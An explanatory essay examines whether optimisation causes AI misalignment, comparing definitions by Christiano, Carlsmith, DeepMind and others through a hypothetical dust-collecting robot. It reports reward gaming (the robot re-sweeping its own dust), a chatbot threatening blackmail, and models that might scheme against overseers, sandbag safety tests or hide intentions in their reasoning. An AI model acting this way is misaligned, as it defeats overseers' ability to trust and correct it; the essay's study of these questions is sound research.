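# Is optimisation the source of AI misalignment? Failed objectives and departures from what creators intend

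## Two accounts of why AI systems do what nobody wanted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes do things that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human intentions or values, and they explain misalignment in two ways. On the optimisation view, it comes from pursuing a bad target. People give a machine a number to increase, the number leaves out something they care about, and the machine increases it anyway. On the divergence view, a system is misaligned whenever its learned behaviour departs from what its creators intended, whatever the cause. Often both descriptions fit the same failure. When they don't, they call for different fixes, because choosing a better number won't help if the original number was fine.

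### Objectives, training and proxies

An objective is a mathematical function that scores what a system does. The score is usually called a reward when higher is better and a loss when lower is better. To optimise is to search for, or select, whatever scores best.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers do not write the behaviour by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers give the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound to learn general patterns from. For a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, developers refine the network for use, partly through reinforcement learning, which gives a positive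 score to outputs that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct.

Developers usually change the weights by gradient descent. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. The developers' wishes affect this calculation only through the examples and the score.

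The score is nearly always a measurable proxy for a goal that nobody measures directly. A rater's approval stands in for a helpful answer, and a click for an interested reader. The classic warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises it, that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. Central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets because those measures moved with inflation, and in most cases, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the relationship then broke down.

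*The Problem with Metrics* adds that in deep learning a measure is, by definition, the target, because training consists of improving a cost function. This is true as a description of training, but the informal version of Goodhart's law is not quantitative. It doesn't specify how good a proxy must be, or how far one can optimise it before the harm outweighs the gain. Later mathematical work has tried to answer these questions.

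### The optimisation view

The worry that machines will do what nobody wanted predates large-scale machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1959 lecture published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared the factory to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it almost drowns him, and to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. He also described a machine that learns to fight nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country really wants, the machine may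 win on points even though the country is destroyed.

Wiener concluded that people must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not just something like it. He was speaking of machines that people cannot efficiently interrupt because the action is too fast and too hard to reverse, and he named the difference in speed between people and machines as one of the main causes of danger. On his account, disaster requires both a wrong purpose and a lost chance to correct it. An owner who read the stock figures every morning would lose a day's worth of bottles but keep his business.

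Later writers focus more on the purpose itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) open *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. They read the wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. They say almost any autonomous system has two components, a specified goal and an optimisation algorithm that computes the best behaviour for that goal. AI research mostly improves the algorithm, on the often unstated assumption that better optimisation brings more value to the user. That assumption holds if the goal is complete, but otherwise a better algorithm can make matters worse. Their example is ranking posts and videos by engagement, which they connect with clickbait, misinformation and addiction.

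Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned the warning into a criticism of his whole field. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the practice of giving a machine an objective and leaving it to work out the rest the "standard model". He traces it to an old idea, running from Aristotle through the economics of expected utility, that an action is intelligent if it can be expected to achieve the actor's objectives. AI researchers adopted this definition for machines, much as control theorists minimise costs and statisticians minimise expected loss. It worked well for chess and Go, where the rules state the objective in full. Outside these artificial settings, Russell argues, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine may take pre-emptive steps to secure whatever objective it has. On his account, a highly competent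 machine could cause a catastrophe simply because people specify their preferences imperfectly, even if it never becomes conscious or invents its own goals.

Russell uses a remark about mathematics to explain why an omission from the objective can do so much damage. When a system optimises a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the remark in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*. Suppose a cleaning robot's score counts dust and ignores noise. If a faster brush picks up slightly more dust and makes much more noise, the robot scores best at the brush's top speed, however small the last gain in dust. The qualifier "often" is needed because an omitted variable goes to an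 extreme when changing it raises the score, and many things people care about have no such connection to the objective.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) states the central claim of this view, that a wrong objective can lead to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Russell would therefore build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

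### The divergence view

The other account starts from the system's behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a briefing from the Washington policy institute CSIS, defines a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This covers mild cases, such as a chatbot that suggests walking when asked how to avoid traffic on the way to a car wash, and more serious ones, such as a model that deceives its user because the deception helps it towards some further goal.

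That definition includes nothing about maximisation, so one can call a chatbot misaligned without first finding an objective that its outputs maximised. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. They call it misaligned in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended.

The divergence view identifies some causes of misalignment but leaves the list open. Bengio and colleagues give two. In goal misspecification, the objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer or user wanted. This is also the mechanism the optimisation view describes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong general lesson from training data that fits the right one equally well. CSIS points to a further source in pre-training, where a network that learns to imitate human writing is exposed to human cheating, bias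 and overconfidence.

A defender of the optimisation view can reply to that last case that predicting text is itself a flawed objective, since nobody wants a faithful imitation of everything people have ever written. The reply has some force, but one can say of any failure that a better objective would have penalised it, and extending the reply to every case would leave the view unable to rule anything out.

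The two accounts part over how a machine comes to have its goal.

Russell writes that machines will pursue fixed objectives that "we ourselves have inserted". This is literally true of a hand-built chess program. Gradient descent, however, only uses the objective to adjust a network's weights, and the trained network may pursue a different objective or none at all.

### Four things that can come apart

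The cleaning robot helps to keep the pieces distinct. It descends from a textbook example. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, warn in a footnote that if you measure a vacuuming agent by the dirt it cleans up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, quickly clean it up and score well. Suppose a company trains a robot with a reward for every gram of dust in its bin. Four things are now in play:

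- what is good for the people affected, such as clean air, a quiet night and some privacy at home;
- what the creators intend, which is a clean floor;
- the objective they write down, grams of dust collected;
- what the trained robot does when someone switches it on.

Suppose the robot learns to tip out its bin and sweep up the same dust again. Its score rises while the floor stays dirty, so it does well on its objective without doing what its creators intended. The company chose that objective because, as Russell and Norvig observe, weighing the dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

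Suppose instead that in every training room most of the dust lay under the window. The robot learns to drive to windows. In a house where the dust gathers by the door, it still goes to the window, where the floor is already clean, and collects no dust. It now fails even at the objective it was trained on. Changing the reward to "cleanliness of the floor" would not have helped, because driving to the window would have earned that reward in the training rooms too.

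In another version, the robot cleans as its creators intended, but they also intended it to map the rooms and send the plan to advertisers, or to run at four in the morning above a neighbour's bedroom. Its behaviour matches their intentions, but those intentions conflict with what is good for the people affected. If creators' intentions are the only standard, this robot is aligned, even though the neighbour has reason to complain.

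*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, and that this objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. These two gaps can offset each other. A robot that trains too briefly to discover the trick with the bin may clean the floor as its makers wanted, even though they gave it a bad objective.

### Where the optimising happens

Optimisation can take place in training, inside the trained system, or in the organisation that built it. Wiener described the difference between training and use in the draughts-playing machines of his day. During a game, optimisation took place inside the machine, which gave numerical weights to factors like pieces gained and mobility, scored each possible move, and played the one with the highest total. Training took place between games, when a learning machine went back over the record and looked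 for the weighting that best matched wins.

Training, which produces a modern network, is certainly a search, but whether the network carries out any search of its own is an empirical question. Russell and Norvig point out that outsiders apply a performance measure to an agent, and that the agent can often score well without any explicit knowledge of it. Their example is a calculator's square-root function. Similarly, the dust robot might compare routes by how much dust each would yield, or it might only have habits that scored well in training.

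The organisation is an optimiser of a different sort. A company may choose grams of dust as its metric because the figure looks good on the box, then set its engineers targets for raising it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites Danny Hillis's comparison of uncontrollable AI systems with fossil-fuel corporations that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. It also describes social media algorithms that maximise clicks and, Russell argues, learn to make users more predictable. In that case a company picked the metric, training selected for it, and the ranking program may or may not plan anything.

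"Optimisation causes misalignment" can therefore be a claim about training, the trained system or the organisation. The claim about training risks being trivial, since training shapes nearly everything a network does, good or bad. It is informative only if it means that stronger selection for the score makes the behaviour worse. The claim about the trained system is that it searches for ways to reach some goal and that this search produces the harm, which cannot be true of a system that has only habits. The claim about the organisation could be true even if the software were a fixed list of rules, and the remedy would then lie more with managers, customers or regulators than with engineers.

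### A test

If optimisation is the source of misalignment, failures should occur only when the objective is flawed, and they should worsen as optimisation pressure rises. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores. It rises with longer training against the same reward, a wider search when the system runs, or tougher targets for staff.

Any failure can be blamed on a "flawed" objective after the fact unless there is a test for flaws. One test is whether the unwanted act scores higher on the objective than what the creators wanted in that situation. Sweeping the same dust twice does, but polishing clean boards under a window does not, so a flawed objective explains only the first.

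The effect of optimisation pressure also needs careful testing. A poor proxy can improve results for a while before it damages them, so a short experiment may end before the damage appears. Harm that grows with training may also come from a fault the system already had, which does more damage as the system becomes more capable. Varying the objective and the pressure separately gives stronger evidence. Suppose the dust robot gets ten times as much practice in the same rooms. If it empties its bin on the carpet more often, and stops once its makers reward a clean floor instead, the optimisation view explains the failure. If it keeps driving to the window under either reward, the failure needs another explanation.

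## How definitions of misalignment differ, and what each one counts

Researchers differ on which failures count as misalignment, and they have to decide this before they can test whether optimisation produces it. Some look at what a system does, some at the reward its makers gave it, and some at what it is trying to do. The choice can settle the question in advance. If a failure counts as misalignment only when a bad objective caused it, then bad objectives cause all misalignment by definition.

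### Behaviour, reward and motive

The broadest definitions are based only on behaviour. CSIS counts any divergence from what developers or users intended as misalignment, and grades it by seriousness. It treats accidental falsehoods as reliability failures, and worries more about a model that exploits a loophole or hides information because doing so advances some objective. The worst case would be a model with a lasting objective that is incompatible with human safety. CSIS says no study has demonstrated such an objective in a deployed frontier model.

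The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A propensity is a standing tendency, so a single slip doesn't count, though the same slip every week might. The report also defines misalignment more narrowly, as a model acquiring goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. This definition excludes a system that repeatedly misbehaves but has no goals, and one whose goals suit its developers but harm everyone else.

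Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, instead define an AI as misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, who include the designer, the user and anyone else the behaviour affects. They take their model from the economics of contracts. An employer would ideally write a contract that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find much the same obstacles in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, nearly every system that learns from a reward is misaligned to some degree, even one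 that behaves well, as the dust-collecting robot would if it never discovered the trick with its bin.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano later called this intent alignment, and said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. Suppose an assistant sets out to buy apples because it wrongly believes its employer wants them. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because it is trying to do whatever the employer wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "doing what the employer wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would be aligned only if it were trying to do the particular thing the employer wants, which it isn't. An aligned AI in Christiano's sense can therefore make moral and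 psychological errors as well as factual ones.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If a system tries to make money on the stock market and fails because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

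Carlsmith admits that the line is hard to draw. In one sense, even the failed trader is trying to do something its designers don't want, because given its false beliefs about which shares will rise, they would be better off if it were trying to lose money. He answers that one has to interpret the system's objectives and abilities together, using common sense, and he offers no rigorous way to do so. He suggests that if the distinction proved unworkable, people could stop talking about alignment and talk about unintended or catastrophic behaviour instead.

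Carlsmith also distinguishes full alignment from practical alignment. A fully aligned system would not misbehave in this way on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned one does not do so on the inputs it will receive. The robot that drives to windows is practically aligned in a house where all the dust gathers under the windows. It can stop being practically aligned when its owner moves house, even though the robot itself has not changed.

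Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) adds a knowledge requirement, defining a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly. A system "knows" about a harm if the harm comes from an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. A program that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority meets this test, though few people would ordinarily say that it knows what it is doing. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. If a chatbot makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the paper classes the result as a mistake rather than misalignment.

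They separate misalignment from three other areas of risk, which are mistakes, misuse and structural risk. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In structural risk, harm emerges from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. They chose these areas to group harms that need similar remedies, and they say the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

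The line between mistakes and misalignment is blurry. One of their examples of a mistake is a system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. But they count a factor as "known" if researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict it. If a probe could detect the sarcasm, the glue advice would arguably count as misalignment, even though the advice and the harm would be the same.

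### Two ways of dividing the problem

Christiano's definition changes how one divides up the work as well as what one counts as misalignment. In a 2018 comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, described two ways to divide the work of building AI systems that do what people want. The first, which he called definition-optimisation, is to define the desired behaviour and then work out how to obtain it. Research that tries to learn a full account of human values for a machine to maximise is an attempt at the definition half. The second, which he called motivation-competence and preferred, is to build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

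For a cleaning robot, starting from a definition means specifying what counts as a properly cleaned house, including what that requires around carpets and sleeping babies, and then training the robot until it achieves that. A developer who starts from motivation would instead build a robot that wants to be useful to the household and will find out for itself about things like a sleeping baby.

Shah's main reason was that the urgent part of the problem lies in a system's motivation. A system that is trying to help may still make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds a successor with worse motives. Someone who starts from a definition has two dangerous problems to solve, because the definition may be wrong and the optimisation may not be robust.

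The two approaches also differ in how much harm a small error can do. By Goodhart's law, a slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad outcomes once a system optimises for it. Shah expected incompetence to cause mostly small problems. He was hopeful that a slightly wrong motive would also do limited damage, since a system nearly willing to accept correction might help people correct it further. He added that this depends a lot on what "slightly" means.

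His other reasons were more practical. People seem to manage the motivation part, since Shah could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, or carry it out. Motivation-competence also leaves room for a system that consults people as it works, which fits awkwardly with a definition fixed in advance. He thought it was easier to apply to systems of limited ability, though a program that recognises handwritten digits is too simple to be trying to help anyone. Finally, researchers had spent a long time modelling AI systems as maximisers of expected utility, which give every outcome a number and choose the action with the highest average, and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

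Shah also listed drawbacks. "Trying" is informal, whereas expected utility has a mathematical theory. Few people had worked on the problem this way, so it wasn't obvious that they would make progress. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like a utility maximiser, which would bring the old problems back, but Shah did not find this argument compelling.

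Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought the division useful but objected to the claim about urgency. The division moves problems he considered crucial out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they look less important. His two examples were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems, both of which take skill as well as goodwill. Dai also thought that an assistant with excellent motives could accidentally corrupt its users' values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or sincerely offer them moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

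Shah replied that a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values and, in the meantime, avoid irreversible, high-impact actions. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because a system may have to be very competent to resist it and cannot take its time, but he thought that problem was further away. Dai answered that nobody can say which actions are irreversible or high-impact without already knowing what matters. For example, to someone who believes that all resources should go towards preventing future suffering, spending them on anything else may be an irreversible loss.

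Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to set research priorities, and said he should not have given lesser urgency as a reason for preferring his own. He still wanted a narrow term, because if "alignment" means whatever makes AI turn out well, it might include making AI better at predicting the world, along with many problems people would have even without AI.

Dai seems to have the better argument about urgency, and Christiano about terminology. We can distinguish failures of motive from failures of skill without deciding which are more dangerous. The further claim that failures of skill are usually small is a prediction about powerful systems, which no definition can support.

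Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of alignment, questioned the idea of "trying" itself. She called intent alignment ill-defined and, to the extent it could be defined, too weak to deal with the core of the problem. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches people act and infers what reward they are pursuing. The program's assumptions about human behaviour might be so poor that it infers an entirely wrong reward. One observer could then say that it is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is, while another could say that it is pursuing something unrelated to the user. Both would be describing the same algorithm, so whether it is aligned seems to depend partly on the interpretation. Shah's reply addressed the danger and did not resolve this problem of definition. He agreed that bad beliefs could in theory lead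 a well-meaning system to catastrophe, but he saw no reason to think this more likely than a system with the wrong goal.

People still disagree about whether AI systems have goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Some respondents objected that AI has no goals of its own, and one blamed the human values that people imprint on a model. But another respondent gave the example of an AI system that sets itself a subtask while moving a database from one language to another, and argued that the subtask is still the AI's goal and can conflict with a human one.

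### Five cases

Five cases show where the definitions part company.

1. A chatbot gets a date wrong once and right on the next nine attempts.
2. The cleaning robot, whose reward is grams of dust, tips out its bin and sweeps up the same dust again.
3. The robot's reward is a clean floor, but it has learned to drive to windows.
4. A user asks a chatbot for an email that will trick people into revealing their passwords. The chatbot writes it, although its developers meant it to refuse.
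5. The robot cleans well and sends plans of people's homes to advertisers, as its makers intended.

The table gives the most natural verdict under each definition. The verdicts for the robot under Christiano's and Carlsmith's definitions assume it is complex enough to have motives or objectives.

| Misaligned if... | 1. Makes a random error | 2. Maximises a flawed reward | 3. Learns the wrong goal from a right reward | 4. Obeys a harmful instruction | 5. Satisfies its makers, harms the public |
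|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour diverges from what developers or users intended (CSIS) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the developers, no for the user | Only if users intended otherwise |
| it acts on a reward that differs from human welfare (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) | No, if the reward was right | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the reward ignores the victims | Yes |
| it is not trying to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | No | Yes | Yes | No, if the user is the operator | No |
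| problems with its objectives cause unintended behaviour (Carlsmith) | No | Yes | Yes | Depends why it obeyed | No |
| it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent (Shah and colleagues) | Probably not: a mistake | Yes, if harmful | Yes, if harmful | No: misuse | No |
| it has a propensity to conflict with people's intentions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Not if it is a one-off | Yes | Yes | Depends whose intentions count | Yes, if society's intentions count |

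All six definitions can count the robot that empties its bin as misaligned, so this classic example of a flawed objective doesn't help us choose between them. The window-seeking robot is a difficult case only for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's definition. It counts as misaligned if their term "reward function" includes whatever goal training produced, but not if the term means only the function the makers wrote down. They probably mean to include that goal, since their examples of misalignment include accidents caused by differences between training and use.

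Random errors matter more for the question of optimisation. If a study found that most failures of capable models were random, the finding would count heavily against the optimisation view under the CSIS definition, which treats random failures as misalignment. It would not affect that view under Carlsmith's definition, which excludes them. Anyone who cites such a finding therefore has to say which definition they are using.

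Whether the chatbot that writes the email counts as misaligned under Carlsmith's definition can depend on why it wrote it. If training taught it to please users above all else, its objectives are at fault and the definition applies. If the user disguised the request as a security exercise and the chatbot fell for it, the problem is its competence. An investigator who sees only the email cannot tell which happened.

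The robot that sends plans of homes to advertisers doesn't fit comfortably into any category of the DeepMind scheme. In Shah and colleagues, misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer did not intend, and structural risks arise from the interplay of many parties. The robot's harm follows from one company's deliberate choice.

### Does every unwanted outcome count?

The CSIS definition is the easiest to apply because it requires no guess about motives or causes, but it may count too many things as misalignment. Participants in an online debate on this question discussed a hypothetical incident report about a navigation app. The app's makers had just released several changes at once, including one that made the app steer drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively.

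On an icy day, seven collisions happen within half an hour on the road out of a ski resort. The app finds a way round on a county road, about 19 miles shorter than the next best route. The county road can take 400 vehicles an hour, and the app has a check to stop it from sending more. But it applies the check to each collision separately, so with seven collisions it can send up to 2,800 vehicles an hour. The road has no mobile reception, so the app receives no sign that traffic has stopped. Over two hours it diverts 5,000 vehicles, the jam grows to 14 miles, and hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

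Neither the makers nor the drivers intended this, so by the CSIS definition the app was misaligned. Any other program with a serious bug would be too. By Carlsmith's definition the app seems not to have been misaligned, since its aim of getting drivers home without overloading the roads was sound and it got a sum wrong, much as his trader got a share price wrong. Under the definition from Shah and colleagues, the answer is mixed. The missing reports from the county road were an extrinsic reason for the failure, but the app had its own record of how many drivers it had diverted.

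Making the app more aggressive probably did make the jam worse, as a defender of the optimisation view might point out. But an app that added up its diversions correctly would have given the county road a terrible score long before the 5,000th car, and the engineers could fix the problem by adding seven numbers together. The app's behaviour was bad by its own objective, so the objective was not at fault by the test of whether the unwanted act scores higher than the wanted one.

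If every unwanted outcome counts as misalignment, optimisation is not its only source, because software has bugs. This definition settles the question trivially, as does defining misalignment by bad objectives. The divergence view avoids this problem by covering only *learned* behaviour. It excludes ordinary bugs such as the hypothetical app's faulty check, which the engineers coded themselves, but covers the robot's habit of driving to windows, which came from training. Because this restriction assumes nothing about objectives, experiments can still test whether optimisation is the only source of misalignment.

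### Whose intentions, and what if nobody had any?

Most of these definitions depend on intentions, and the people who build and use an AI system can intend different things. In the password email example, the user wants the chatbot to write the email and the developers want it to refuse. The CSIS definition counts divergence from what developers *or* users intended, so taken literally, it makes the chatbot misaligned whether it writes the email or refuses. The International AI Safety Report leaves the choice of whose intentions count to "the context". That is reasonable in a survey of the field, but it lets two readers reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

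Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies this to AI, and argues that asking when misalignment tends to arise is more productive than asking which values are correct. On this account, misalignment arises whenever an AI system has misspecified objectives, or whenever people and the system have different information. A capable system and its user nearly always each have some information the other lacks. Misalignment is therefore normal on this account, as it is for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, and the useful question is how bad it is.

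Engineers have terms for part of the distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "specification" for a definition of the behaviour people want. Verification means giving reasons to believe that a system meets its specification. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The robot that sends home plans to advertisers would pass verification, but its makers and their customers would disagree about whether it passes validation, because that depends on whose needs it has to meet.

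Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone can find a neutral answer. Drawing on Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they argue that no coherent social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's interests into one score, can rest only on each person's view of their own good. Society has to judge collectively which values to pursue, and some people's values will lose. So even if human values could be written as a quantity to maximise, a system that maximised it would be misaligned with somebody.

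Sometimes nobody had a relevant intention. Suppose the cleaning robot sweeps a wedding ring into the bin with the dust. No one at the company had thought about wedding rings, so it is hard to say that the robot departed from their intentions. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty with a robot's reaction to an asteroid impact, and suggests that in such cases one might ask whether the behaviour *would be* unwanted. He doesn't use "unwanted" as his general standard because it covers too much. People might want AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, to help them find love, but its inability to do so doesn't make it misaligned.

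A general intention can cover some behaviour that designers did not foresee. Carlsmith notes that the designers of the Go program AlphaGo did not foresee its moves but intended it to play well. The case is harder when a company expects its system to misbehave and releases it anyway. Carlsmith would call the misbehaviour unintended, but admits that this isn't particularly principled. For example, a company might know that its chatbot flatters people and ship it because flattery keeps customers. The chatbot is misaligned if the flattery counts as unintended, but if the company has accepted flattery as part of the product, the chatbot is doing what its makers want and the complaint is against them.

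Contract law offers another way to fill gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention hurricanes, but if one destroys the crop, the parties probably did not mean to require delivery. Law and custom can supply the missing terms. They propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions in a similar way. A robot that could do this would leave the ring on the table, because people generally know what a wedding ring is worth to its owner. It would be meeting a standard that came from the society around its makers. Definitions based on creators' intentions therefore have to draw on social and ethical goals in cases those intentions don't cover.

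### When one kind of alignment works against another

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that progress under one definition doesn't always bring progress under the others, which makes the differences between definitions matter more. They sort uses of the term "AI alignment" by what people are trying to align and with what, and describe three ideals.

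*Task reliability* compares a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. Under this definition, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. *Social judiciousness* applies to a deployed system in its real surroundings, which is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. *Takeover avoidance* applies to very powerful future systems, which are misaligned if they optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. Because this third definition includes optimisation, anyone who uses it will find optimisation in every case of misalignment.

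The standards conflict most clearly in recommendation systems. A system that raises the share of people who click has done its task reliably, but if it also makes them addicted or polarised, it has failed by the social standard. Jha and colleagues find less obvious conflicts with takeover avoidance. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to invent fewer facts, but someone worried about takeover may object that the same work makes models more capable, and may prefer it to come with specific safeguards. Similarly, a model that better understands its own situation might make fewer incompetent errors, but if it had bad goals, it would also be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on tests.

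It is easier to check for one thing people want than for everything they don't want. Developers can test whether a model solves more mathematics problems, but they cannot list every way it might go wrong. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which invented facts more often than GPT-4.5, an earlier model. They also warn that training a model to keep its visible reasoning inoffensive would make the reasoning look better to developers, but might teach the model to hide what it intends to do.

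Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves several ideals at once, but they doubt that this is typical. Filtering harmful material out of training data may help with both social harm and takeover, while barely reducing the abilities developers want. But an inspector who checks a model for demographic bias learns little about whether it can copy itself to other computers. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating the two concerns.

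They show that the ideals can conflict, but not how often. They don't establish how often making a model invent fewer facts also improves the skills it would need for scheming, or whether models that better understand their situation are also better at deliberately failing safety tests. Until someone measures these effects, the case for a conflict with takeover avoidance rests largely on reasoning about systems that don't yet exist. The conflict over recommendations doesn't depend on such forecasts, because the developer and the critic can look at the same rise in clicks and disagree about whether the system is aligned.

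## Whether human goals can be written as a quantity to maximise

On the optimisation view, objectives fail because of what they leave out, so the natural remedy is to add the missing terms. A recommendation company, for example, could subtract points for addiction and polarisation, and keep adding terms until the score covered every complaint. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the form of the objective is also at fault, because what people care about doesn't fit on a single scale. If they are right, a machine that maximises one number will go wrong somewhere, whichever number its makers choose. Adding terms could fully correct the objective only if a correct number exists.

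### What a single number requires

Economists call the number a utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit a utility function if they meet four conditions, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out as follows:

- completeness: the person can rank any two options, including gambles, or call them equal;
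- transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- continuity: preferences vary smoothly as outcomes become more or less probable;
- independence: a preference between A and B survives when both come with the same fixed chance of some third outcome C.

Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. It shows only that a person who meets the conditions chooses *as if* maximising the average value of some utility function, whether or not they think in numbers. This gives defenders of optimisation a strong argument. If someone's goals are coherent in this sense, such a function exists, and a machine that shared the person's beliefs and maximised the function's average value would choose as they would.

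Defenders of the conditions often argue that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Starting with juice, they would pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to get the juice back. This "money pump" makes transitivity look like a requirement of reason, but completeness is harder to defend.

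### Two careers

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains how to test whether the two are equally good, using what Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. If they were exactly equal, raising the lawyer's salary by £1,000 would make the legal career better. Yet someone who was torn before the rise may be just as torn after it, which suggests the careers were not equally good.

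No utility function can describe this person's preferences. If the legal career gets 70 points, the musical career must also get 70, since neither is better. The better-paid legal career is better than the original one, so it must get more, say 71. But then it also scores higher than the musical career, although the person denies that it is better. The same problem arises with any other numbers, because if two options have equal scores, any improvement to one gives it the higher score.

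Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Some doubt that such options exist, because when a person can't decide which of two careers is better for them, one may still be better without their knowing it. Others, including John Broome, think such examples only show that "better" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. Broome's argument rests on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Chang accepts the examples and proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She calls it "on a par", and it might hold between Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Only the first view, that the person doesn't know which option is better, leaves one correct set of numbers for scoring the options. Even then, a developer could not find those numbers by watching someone who doesn't know them either.

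Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's argument that an agent with gaps in its rankings can protect itself from exploitation by refusing any offer worse than something it has already turned down. Otherwise, the musician could swap into a slightly worse legal career, then into a slightly worse musical career, and finally pay to get the original musical career back. Under Thornley's rule, the musician would refuse the worse musical career, having already given up the original.

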